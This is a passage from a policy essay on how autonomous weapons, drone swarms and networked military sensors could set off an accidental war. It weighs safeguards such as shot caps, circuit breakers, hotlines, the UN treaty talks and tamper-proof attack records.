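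The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, and a year later it hired companies to write software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of them. Recent public demonstrations have been much smaller. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes a test in Maryland by the company Auterion. An operator assigned five drones carrying chalk bombs to five spots on a tank and pressed one button, and the drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves. Because each drone homed in on its own assigned spot, the final attack needed little of the coordination that defines a swarm. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests Bradley as a Carrier for FireAnt UGVs* (2026) describes an August 2026 video by the company Swarmbotics AI that shows an American armoured vehicle with five small ground robots on its side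 racks.

Hälterlein names China among the countries researching military swarms, but it is unclear what swarms or other autonomous weapons Chinese units have in service. Israel used a swarm in combat against Hamas as early as May 2021, but its task was to search for targets and relay information.

Bolen observes in *Achtung—Swarm!* (2025) that forces have so far used combat drones singly or in small groups. There is no public record of two swarms fighting each other in war. The closest event was a contest between American military academies, in which each team flew up to 25 drones with simulated weapons. Clark and colleagues report that drones did better when a common program assigned their targets than when each chased the nearest enemy.

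### Jamming, batteries and cheap losses

Swarms depend on radio links between their members, which an enemy can jam. In another of Clark and colleagues' simulations, underwater robots searched an area while some of them were lost at random. To cover 80 percent of the area, robots that could not communicate needed about ten times the effective swarm size of robots that could. Effective swarm size combines the robots' number, speed and sensor range with their rate of loss. A jammed swarm could similarly become separate drones that neither share false alarms nor divide an attack among themselves.

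Engineers are trying to keep drones working when they lose communication, but this could make accidents harder to correct. *UC-PSRO* cut links at random during training so that simulated drones learned to act on old or purely local information. If real drones could do the same, one of them might continue an attack because it had missed the message that the first detection was false.

Small drones also have short ranges and little battery power. Altmann and Sauer estimate that very small ones could carry a few hundred grams at most and would need a larger vehicle to bring them close to a target. If each drone can fly for half an hour, keeping one on watch for a day takes 48 flights, and keeping 100 on watch takes 4,800. Two such swarms could face each other during a short crisis but would struggle to do so for months. A lasting confrontation is more plausible between uncrewed boats or underwater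 vehicles, which can wait for long periods without using much energy.

A clash between swarms could be less dangerous because the drones are cheap. Leaders may find it easier to ignore losing 30 drones than losing one crewed ship. A commander who can replace the drones within a week also has less reason to let them fire at the first sign of an attack.

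## What connected devices add

The drones in a swarm share what they detect. Armed forces are also building much larger networks, in which a satellite, a ship's radar and a soldier's handset all contribute to one picture of the battlefield. Distant launchers then fire at what appears on it. Such a network can pass a false sign of attack to weapons whose own sensors detected nothing. It can also reveal that the sign is false if other sensors were watching the same place.

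### From smart devices to military networks

The Internet of Things consists of ordinary objects, such as doorbell cameras and heating controls, that contain sensors or processors and exchange data over a network. Its military form, the Internet of Military Things, is also called the "Internet of Battle Things". In *The Internet of Battle Things*, which followed a US Army Research Laboratory planning meeting in November 2015, Kott, Swami and West (2016) expected sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and devices worn by soldiers to exchange data and plan together. They thought such networks would probably dominate warfare within 20 to 30 years.

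The participants considered a million devices per square kilometre a reasonable target for research, because a brigade in a large city might use civilian devices as well as its own. If each device gave one false reading a year, a network covering 100 square kilometres would receive about three false readings a second. Software would have to condense the data before people saw it. The participants guessed at a factor of 10¹⁵, which would reduce a petabyte to a single character. A key risk Kott and his colleagues saw in this was that misleading information could prompt someone to act, with a worse result than if the information had never arrived.

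In 2017 the laboratory founded a research alliance on the subject, with $25 million for the first five years. The University of Illinois, which leads the alliance, summarises Kott's vision as a battlefield of robots, some as small as insects, and "cyber robots", which are programs that relay information and protect devices from malware.

The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control plan, which dates from 2019, aims to connect selected forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, found that progress was slow, that the armed services were still building their networks mostly in isolation, and that excessive secrecy kept them from sharing data. Officials first promoted the plan as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people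 now largely regard this idea as unrealistic.

Parts of the plan have since moved faster. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army began giving a whole corps its new command network in September 2026. A contract worth up to $1.8 billion will extend the network to more units, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). The Maven Smart System, which merges data from many sources to speed up targeting, had more than 100,000 users by September, twice as many as in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who credited the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. China is pursuing a counterpart to the plan called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, according to *Pentagon's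 CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024).

Very little has been written connecting the Internet of Things to accidental war. Engineers write mainly about performance and security, as in *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* (2025). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that automatic retaliation by several combatants could turn a false alarm into full-scale war, but it mentions sensors only because they produce more information than people can handle. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems*, an Australian defence paper, comes closer to making the connection, arguing that autonomy in command networks speeds up war and that errors can escalate a conflict when the other side takes them for deliberate acts. Klare worries about weapons that communicate with each other, though mostly within swarms. The case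 that connected devices make accidental war more likely therefore depends on combining engineers' warnings with accidents that did not lead to war.

### One detection from sensor to weapon

Suppose a coastal radar in the southern state on the strait picks up a fast object 30 kilometres away. The radar's computer turns the echo into a position and speed and sends them over the network. By then, people have already decided which sensors may supply data for firing. A commander could allow military radars to do so but limit civilian cameras to warnings.

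Fusion software then compares the radar report with reports from other sensors to identify which ones describe the same object. It merges those into a track, a running record of the object's position, course and probable identity. A matching error can combine a friendly aircraft's position with a missile's speed. The software labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown, and an operator with more information can change the label.

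A command program then picks the launcher best placed to hit the object. If the rules require approval, an officer sees the track and the proposed weapon and decides whether to fire. This is the clearest chance to stop a mistake, but the officer may have no time to examine the reports behind the track. After launch, the network can send the missile the object's updated position. Some missiles can also be ordered to self-destruct or turn away, which gives people a last chance to stop the strike if the link still works.

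The US Navy already uses a system of this kind, the Cooperative Engagement Capability. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, it combines a ship's own sensor data with data from other ships and aircraft, including their identification measurements. The ship's combat system can use the resulting tracks to attack targets, so a ship may fire based partly on what other ships' sensors detected. The office reported that Navy testers had not operationally tested the version on ships with the Aegis combat system during the period it reviewed, and that they expected to finish a test in fiscal year 2026.

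Without the officer's approval, the whole chain would be an autonomous weapon, even though no single part both finds and attacks the target.

### False data on several screens

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier group the cruiser was protecting. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both men aboard the jet ejected and survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

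Several systems should have prevented this. The carrier group's ships and aircraft shared their positions over a radio network, Link 16, and used an electronic query system to identify friendly aircraft. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening and had worked poorly for weeks. The query system was not working either, but the crew members on duty did not know it. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

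According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire.

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The Gettysburg case fits this only partly, because several different things went wrong that night. But a Navy officer told reporters that the query system's software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and was "across the board" in the fleet. A second ship with the same flaw would have been a poor check on the first, however good the link between them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat software.

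The Navy puts more weight on people. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command emphasizes a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the carrier group, and of crew members on the cruiser who would speak up when they thought a decision was wrong ("forceful backup"). Investigators held the captain responsible because the available information, taken together, did not justify firing. This weakens the case against networks, since the ship had access to correct information and a better crew might have used it. But the crew relied on systems it wrongly believed were working, and a machine with the same inputs and no independent check could have made the same mistake.

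On 11 October 2023, four days after the Hamas attack, Israel's automated detection system falsely reported dozens of unknown aircraft across the north of the country, according to FDD's *False Alarm of Hezbollah Aircraft Infiltration Underlines Israeli Concern of Multi-Front War* (2023). Many people thought a second front was opening. An army spokesman called the alarm an error but could not yet say whether a machine or a person had caused it, according to Al Arabiya's *Israel army says no missile launch detected from Lebanon after ‘infiltration’ warning* (2023). The army took about two hours to check the reports and give the all-clear. Launchers acting on the same reports without approval would have fired before then.

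Errors can also remain in a database for years. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributes at least 175 deaths to a US "targeting error". According to *CNN* (Σγούρδου, 2026), a Greek account of that broadcaster's reporting, American personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the target database. Every unit that looks up such an entry gets the same wrong information, and even a perfect radar would not correct it.

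The Minab strike happened after the war had begun. In peacetime, a similar database entry could be more dangerous if it listed a rival's radar aircraft as an ordinary drone.

Friendly fire has continued to bring down American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. The investigation into the F-16's loss is still open, so it is too early to say whether the data links were at fault.

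### Links between distant theatres

Shared software could carry an error from one region to another. Suppose Iranian boats attack a tanker, and analysts in the Gulf add the boats' radar signature to a list of hostile signatures. That decision is sensible for the Gulf. But if the list updates automatically worldwide, a patrol on the other side of Asia may soon classify fishing boats with the same commercial radar as hostile, even though nobody in that region decided to add the signature.

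This danger follows from how engineers could design such networks, but no accident described here demonstrates it. The isolation that GAO criticised also offers some protection, because errors can't spread automatically between systems that aren't connected. Analysts often still read data from one screen and type it into another system, a method the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis. This is slow and introduces errors, but a person sees each item before passing it on.

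Maven is removing some of those gaps. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data, as Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief. Two separate systems that disagree give an analyst a reason to look again, and a single system gives no such warning. The loss may be small if the old systems all drew on the same sources. (Some networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an error on them could have much worse results.)

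### Hacked sensors and borrowed devices

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal that makes a boat appear to be on the wrong side of a border. Hacking means breaking into the computers that process the data. *CAPD* (2022) warns that an enemy could take over battlefield sensors to mislead commanders or the AI that controls autonomous units. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, adds that devices may pass on each other's errors as well as the enemy's deliberate distortions, and considers malware perhaps the most dangerous attack on these devices.

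A hacked sensor does not have to belong to either state in a crisis. A third country, or a group that wanted a war, could plant a false track and leave the two governments to blame each other. Kott's proposed defence would make the cause of a failure even harder to identify. Autonomous programs would hunt malware inside military devices, mostly without human guidance, and might break a friendly computer while doing so. If a radar failed during a crisis, its operators would have to consider whether the cause was a fault, an attack or their own protective software. But Kott would let the programs take destructive action only on the computer where they run, so they could not start the kind of cyber exchange that Velez-Green described.

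Tracing an attack can take weeks. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May, more than ten weeks later. Their agencies may have known much sooner, and the invasion made the culprit fairly easy to guess. The hackers did not plant false data in the devices, so the case is better evidence of slow attribution and damage far from the target than of deception.

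The modems were commercial products, and armies will probably rely on more such equipment. Kott and his colleagues expected soldiers in a city to use local cameras and networks that they could assume little about beforehand, and expected combatants to attack each other through these systems. Household devices are often easy to take over. *Role of Cybersecurity and Blockchain in Battlefield of Things* (2022) gives the older example of Mirai, malware that used printers, cameras and baby monitors to flood websites with traffic.

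Civilian devices can also spread a military error among the public. TWZ's *False alarm over aerial infiltration in northern Israel amid Hezbollah fears* reported, citing Haaretz, that human error caused an app that warns residents to malfunction during the Israeli false alarm. The app added to the confusion, and public panic can put pressure on leaders. But neither the app nor Mirai gave a weapon a false target. A hacked doorbell camera might do so, but this is still speculative, and a commander can prevent it by barring such devices from supplying data used for firing.

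### More sensors as a safeguard

Networks can also catch errors. Suppose three sensors watch the same stretch of sea, each gives a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three give a false alarm on the same check is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten checks a day, that would happen about once every 270 years.

If a shared fault, such as a bad software update, also made all three sensors err together in one check in a thousand, the chance of a joint error would rise about a thousandfold, to slightly more than one in a thousand. At ten checks a day, a joint error would occur about every hundred days. A fourth sensor with the same fault would barely reduce that risk, although if all four sensors erred independently, the risk would be only one in 100 million.

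The fault also makes three matching alarms weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose a real attack is under way in one check in 10,000 and the sensors never miss one. With independent errors, three matching alarms are correct about 99 percent of the time. With the shared fault, they are correct only about 9 percent of the time, because false joint alarms are ten times as common as real attacks. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident.

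Requiring every sensor to agree also makes the system miss more real attacks. If each sensor misses a real attack 10 percent of the time, again independently, a system that requires all three to agree misses 27 percent of attacks. One that requires any two to agree misses about 3 percent, but its false alarm rate rises to roughly 3 in 10,000. Commanders who fear a surprise attack will tend to prefer the second rule, even though it makes a mistaken shot about 300 times as likely.

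Combining different kinds of sensor gives the best protection against false readings. Sunlight on a wing may cause a false reading in an infrared camera, but the sunlight makes no sound and produces no radar echo. Kott and his colleagues thought large and varied networks might help defeat deception because "lying consistently is difficult". An army with plenty of devices can also disconnect any it suspects.

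An enemy can get around cross-checking between sensors by repeating a harmless manoeuvre until the network learns to treat it as normal, then using it to cover an attack. Cross-checking should therefore work better against accidents than against a clever opponent, and accidents are the main danger in an accidental war. For a quiet border, this is a fairly strong argument for networks, provided people look for faults the sensors share and allow time for conflicting readings to appear.

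### Weapons without a link

Commanders can avoid network errors by giving a weapon no radio link. The Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas, so nobody could send them a false track or hack them in flight, but nobody could call them back either. An unlinked drone can still make mistakes on its own, decoys can fool its camera, and someone could tamper with its software before launch. Twenty such drones with identical software may also make the same mistake at the same time without exchanging any messages.

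Whether it is better to link drones depends partly on how often a recall gets through. Suppose one of 20 linked drones makes a false detection and all 20 attack. If a recall reaches 18 of them, two still hit the wrong target. Without links, only the drone that made the mistake would have attacked. In this example, the linked drones do less harm only if the recall reaches more than 95 percent of them. Links become more attractive if a drone needs confirmation from a different kind of sensor before it attacks, and less attractive if the enemy is jamming.

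Networking and autonomy are separate sources of danger, and a weapon can have either one without the other. Kott envisioned a vast network in which people still controlled the munitions, though he warned that this scenario assumed combatants would respect a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

| | Linked to a network | No link |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides to fire | The officer may act on false shared data | The crew may misread its own sensors and cannot check with others |
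| The weapon decides to fire | One error can send many weapons, but a recall may reach them | The error stays with one weapon, but nobody can recall it |

The Gettysburg belongs in the top left of the table and the Zaporizhzhia drones in the bottom right. If a state removes human approval from a network like the Gettysburg's, that network moves to the bottom left, where a flash war could spread furthest.

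Engineers could also build a weapon that attacks only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. If the link fails, the weapon holds fire or returns to base. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the signal. A commander might accept that risk on a quiet border, where a drone's failure to fire usually does no harm. In battle, this would make the weapon useless whenever jamming was heavy, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

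## Whether a clash between machines could be halted in time

The third premise is that nothing will halt an exchange of fire before it has gone too far. People monitoring the machines will often be too slow to intervene, as the carrier group's officers were when the USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets in 2024. Anything that stops machines within seconds must therefore be in their software before the first shot. Some such limits don't require an agreement with the enemy.

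### Limits that one side can set alone

A commander can limit where and for how long a weapon may attack, which targets it may attack, and how many shots it may fire. Suppose the southern state on the strait lets its uncrewed boats fire only within 10 kilometres of its coast, only until midnight, only at uncrewed vessels, and no more than 50 times. A northern boat that retreats beyond 10 kilometres is then safe from them, and at midnight they stop firing unless an officer renews the permission. They should also kill nobody, provided their software can tell a crewed vessel from an uncrewed one.

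Governments already accept some of these limits on paper. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The UN experts' report of September 2026 includes limits on the types of target and on an operation's scale, duration and area. It also asks states to make it possible, where feasible, to switch a weapon off, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article on the UN talks.

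Autonomous weapons need fixed limits in place of a crew's judgment. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A captain can follow that order and even ignore part of it when circumstances change, but software will keep following its rules after they stop making sense. A commander who deploys autonomous weapons in a crisis therefore commits in advance to certain actions, and limits keep that commitment small.

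In a rapid exchange, the number of shots matters most. In the earlier illustration, each shot draws two in reply every two seconds. Suppose a northern boat fires by mistake, and the south has capped its boats at 50 shots while the north has no limit.

| Seconds after the mistake | Northern shots | Southern shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 2 | | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | |
| 6 | | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | |
| 10 | | 32 |
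| 12 | 64 | |
| 14 | | 8 (the cap prevents another 120) |
| 16 | 16 | |

The exchange ends after 16 seconds and 151 shots, because the northern boats have nothing left to reply to. The disadvantage for the south is that it receives 101 of those shots and fires only 50. With a southern cap of ten, the exchange would end after 8 seconds and 31 shots. One side can therefore stop the exchange by itself, as long as the other side's weapons fire only in reply. If the northern software goes on attacking boats that have fallen silent, the clash continues even after the cap stops the southern fire.

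A rule to evade before firing can end the exchange even earlier. The shooting tends to die out if the two sides' average numbers of replies per shot, multiplied together, come to less than 1. If the north answers each shot with two, the south must average fewer than 0.5. Southern boats that evade four shots out of five and answer the fifth with two average 0.4, which gives a product of 0.8 and an expected total of only seven shots, five of them northern. But the south cannot measure the northern rate in advance, a sudden turn can look like an attack, and fixed sites such as a clifftop radar station cannot move out of the way.

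Designers can also build in a delay. If southern boats wait 30 seconds before each reply and the north still answers in two seconds, ten rounds take 2 minutes 40 seconds instead of 20 seconds. A supervisor could use that time to cancel a reply, though some boats might be destroyed while waiting.

Recall means calling back weapons that have already been launched. On a 10-kilometre flight, an officer has minutes to recall a slow drone but only seconds to recall a missile. Nobody can recall a drone that has no radio link.

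All these limits have military drawbacks. An enemy who learned of a 50-shot cap could send 50 decoys and then attack. An army could reduce this risk by capping only shots at boats and launchers and letting its defences intercept any number of incoming missiles. It might also keep the number secret, but then the cap would not reassure the other side.

Weapons could be built to stop in time, using a simple counter that halts them at a set cap. It is much less certain that commanders would leave the counter switched on, because they will be most tempted to raise the cap when they fear an attack. Public documents don't reveal what caps, if any, armed forces now use.

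### Circuit breakers

A cap on one side's shots is a simple circuit breaker, a rule or device that halts automated activity when it passes a set limit. The term comes from electrical wiring, but people who apply it to weapons are thinking of stock exchanges.

The New York Stock Exchange adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 during most of the day stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it until the next day. The crash of May 2010 showed that a market-wide breaker could fail to trigger when the prices of particular shares moved chaotically, so regulators added halts for individual shares.

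These trading halts depend on the exchange's power over every trader. The exchange's computers receive all the orders, measure one price that everybody accepts, and can refuse all new orders at once. Traders lose nothing to rivals by stopping, because their rivals have to stop too, and nobody has to trust anyone else's promise to stop.

Even when someone has the power to impose a halt, doing so can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in its first week, and regulators suspended it. Many analysts blamed traders who had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Programmers might likewise set a weapon to fire its remaining missiles just before an expected pause.

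The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American army officer, a mathematician and a military ethicist, proposes a circuit breaker for military AI. Arms treaties would require every state to build it into its AI systems. The breaker would rely on an "escalation metric" combining measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support software on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

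They admit that a financial exchange's circuit breaker can't be applied directly to a battlefield, because nobody has central control there. They propose a treaty and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. But that organisation inspects factories and stockpiles over weeks or months, and it cannot stop a member's weapon in flight. The United States and China also seem very unlikely to give a foreign body a switch that could disarm their fleets.

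A treaty could instead leave each state in charge of its own switch. The two switches would then have to trip at the same time, but each side would count shots with its own sensors and get a different total. In the earlier example of two swarms of 100 drones, where each drone destroys one enemy drone every ten seconds, a swarm that paused three seconds before the other would lose about 30 drones. The other side's delay would look like a trick to the side that paused first.

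A circuit breaker that pauses the fighting could favour aggressors. An attacker could keep its operations just below the threshold that triggers the pause, or seize an island quickly and let the pause protect its gain. To reduce this danger, the proposal suggests using metrics that detect subtler attacks and allowing defenders to respond in proportion. But if "in proportion" means one shot for each shot received, the exchange will on average neither grow nor shrink. Under the proposal, defenders may also have to accept tactical defeats to avoid a wider war. A government might accept the loss of a few uncrewed boats, but probably not the loss of an inhabited island.

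Separate caps avoid most of these problems. If each state limits its own boats to 50 shots, neither relies on the other to stop at the same instant, and neither can freeze the other's forces by manipulating a shared measure. The caps don't guarantee the equal treatment that traders get from an exchange, but rival states have no way to provide that anyway.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Rivals can also agree on ways to avoid clashes or to talk once one has begun. These agreements are examples of confidence-building measures, which states take alone or together to build trust and prevent unwanted wars.

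The best-known hotline links Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders could take many hours to arrive. A hotline is no help in the first 20 seconds of an exchange, but within minutes or hours one government can use it to report a malfunction, announce that it has switched its weapons off and ask the other to do the same. That could halt a slow exchange between drones or prevent a second clash after a fast one.

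Installing a hotline doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. There was no fighting to stop, so the case is an imperfect guide to what would happen in a real clash.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to prevent clashes between their navies. Their warships had often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and their aircraft had made mock attacks on ships. The two navies agreed to avoid collisions, keep clear of each other's formations, signal their movements, and not simulate attacks on each other. Naval officers met every year to review incidents away from the publicity of a crisis.

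Dangerous incidents became rarer afterwards, although relations between the two countries were also improving. The agreement could not stop a captain who had orders to make contact. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The crews could tell that the bumping was not an attack, and they decided not to fire.

Michael Horowitz, who doubts that armed forces will be reckless with automation, has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would set common rules for how rivals' uncrewed and autonomous vehicles behave near each other, and create a regular channel for discussing incidents. Negotiating it would take months or years, but once engineers had written the rules into the software, a boat could follow them within a fraction of a second.

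A rule keeping uncrewed boats 10 kilometres apart instead of 2 would make an exchange of missiles about five times slower, if each side waits for the previous shot to land. Unlike a rule about software, this one is easy to check, because each side can measure the distance with its own radar. But it is hard to follow in a narrow strait, or where both states send patrols to the same reef to assert ownership.

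The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader but does less to manage encounters. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They pledged to test military AI, give it well-defined uses, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't give its members a crisis channel. Over months or years, it could encourage states to build limits into their systems that work within seconds. But neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by the end of 2024, so it did not cover the pairs of rivals that worry analysts most.

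Direct talks with China have been difficult. Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reported in 2022 that China's military had refused an American request in 2021 to discuss the risks of military AI. His account gives only the American side. American and Chinese diplomats did discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but such meetings cannot replace talks between the naval officers who decide how close their boats may go.

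### The United Nations talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

The experts' report of September 2026, produced over three years with 30 days of formal meetings, calls for limits on area, time and targets, responsible human command, and measures against automation bias. It aims to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. But an uncrewed boat may start a war by sinking another uncrewed boat in an empty sea, even if it breaks none of those rules.

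The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that body of law, complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but was left out of the final text. Such a ban would have come closest to addressing accidental war, though it would have been hard to apply because a weapon that is predictable when tested alone may become unpredictable when it meets a rival's.

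Austria also thought the result fell well short. Its representative told a preparatory meeting in September that a few delegations had demanded important deletions at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. At the same meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

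Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's interpretation of the report. Turkey takes the text to allow a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Returning fire is a form of self-protection, so on that interpretation the report permits the behaviour that would keep an exchange of fire between two fleets going.

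In November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next, and accounts of the result differ. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported a deal to begin work on an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised that there was no mandate for a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) said the meeting had failed to launch negotiations.

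Under the conference's final document, the experts must draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. In 2028 they must report to the member states and recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The document does not contain the word "negotiate". The conference therefore did not start treaty negotiations, but it did not rule out a treaty. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument.

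The result lies between the proposals that states had considered, as figures from 日本時事新聞 show.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
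| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The draft's wording became weaker during the last night. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three neither was in the draft.

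Many states support a treaty, but most of the states that matter for accidental war are not among them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to urge a move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but a treaty without those governments would not control what happens when their weapons meet.

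Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, states would still have to adopt and ratify it. For the next few years, the talks can affect the risk of accidental war only indirectly, by making particular limits seem normal to the people who design weapons and write rules of engagement.

### The strategic case for a ban

Most campaigners for a ban cite the danger to civilians or the indignity of being killed by a machine. Altmann and Sauer add that a ban would make the major military powers more secure. If two rivals observed a ban, there would be an officer at each step of an exchange, and nearly every step would take seconds or minutes longer. The two would benefit even if no other state joined.

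A ban would help even if only one side observed it. That side's officers might then decide on half of the shots in an exchange, and could stop firing back once they suspected a malfunction. But their side alone would bear the risk of pausing, so a government would be unlikely to accept a ban its rival had refused.

An American working paper of 4 November 2026 argues against a binding treaty mainly on practical grounds. States can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The paper also argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. This may be a reasonable answer to humanitarian objections, but greater precision doesn't make a false alarm at sea any safer, because an accurate strike on the wrong ship is still an attack.

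A better objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that earlier limits on weapons often failed. According to CNAS, governments tried around 1900 to restrict new weapons such as poison gas and bombs dropped from the air. Their rules often did not suit the forms these weapons later took, and restraint frequently collapsed once a war began, even when both sides had wanted it. A ban on autonomous weapons could collapse in the same way, because jamming would give armies a strong reason to abandon it.

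A ban that broke down once war began would fail to protect civilians in wartime, but it might still prevent an accidental war, because it would have to hold only until the war started. It would be hardest to maintain during the crisis beforehand, when commanders could load new software within hours and might expect the enemy to be doing the same.

A rule narrower than a full ban might be enough. Two states could agree that in peacetime no machine may attack the other's ships, vehicles, aircraft or launchers without a person's approval, while automatic defences could still shoot down incoming missiles. The states would give up much less, but would still prevent the return fire that a flash war depends on. An automatic defence could still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot battery did with the British Tornado.

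### Checking what the software does

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether it waits for human approval. Two identical aircraft may differ only in their software, which a technician could change hours after an inspector read the code. Few governments would let a rival read that code. In a September statement, Turkey objected to any duty to share source code or training data.

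Networks also make it hard to decide what to inspect. The UN description depends on what a combination of parts can do, so Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that a sensor or a data program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. On that reading, the description might cover a large share of an armed force's computers.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking attacks instead of weapons. Their "glass box" would keep a tamper-proof record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands. If another state claimed that a machine had chosen the target, the accused government could open the record to an international body to show that a person had chosen it.

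The government must also prove that nobody rewrote the record afterwards. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits calculated from the whole file. The recorder calculates the hash when the attack happens and sends it to the international body. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing a single frame of video would produce a different one. Inspectors who later receive the file recalculate the hash and compare the two. A typical hash is only 32 bytes long, so even a poor radio link could carry it. If a drone explodes on impact, the console from which an operator approved the attack can still keep the record.

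A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the attack. Software could have generated the operator's command, or the operator could have approved the attack out of habit without looking. A government could also leave some attacks unrecorded and blame the missing records on lost drones. In a large war, inspectors could check only a sample. If 10 attacks in 1,000 lacked human approval and inspectors examined 50 at random, they would have about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one of the 10.

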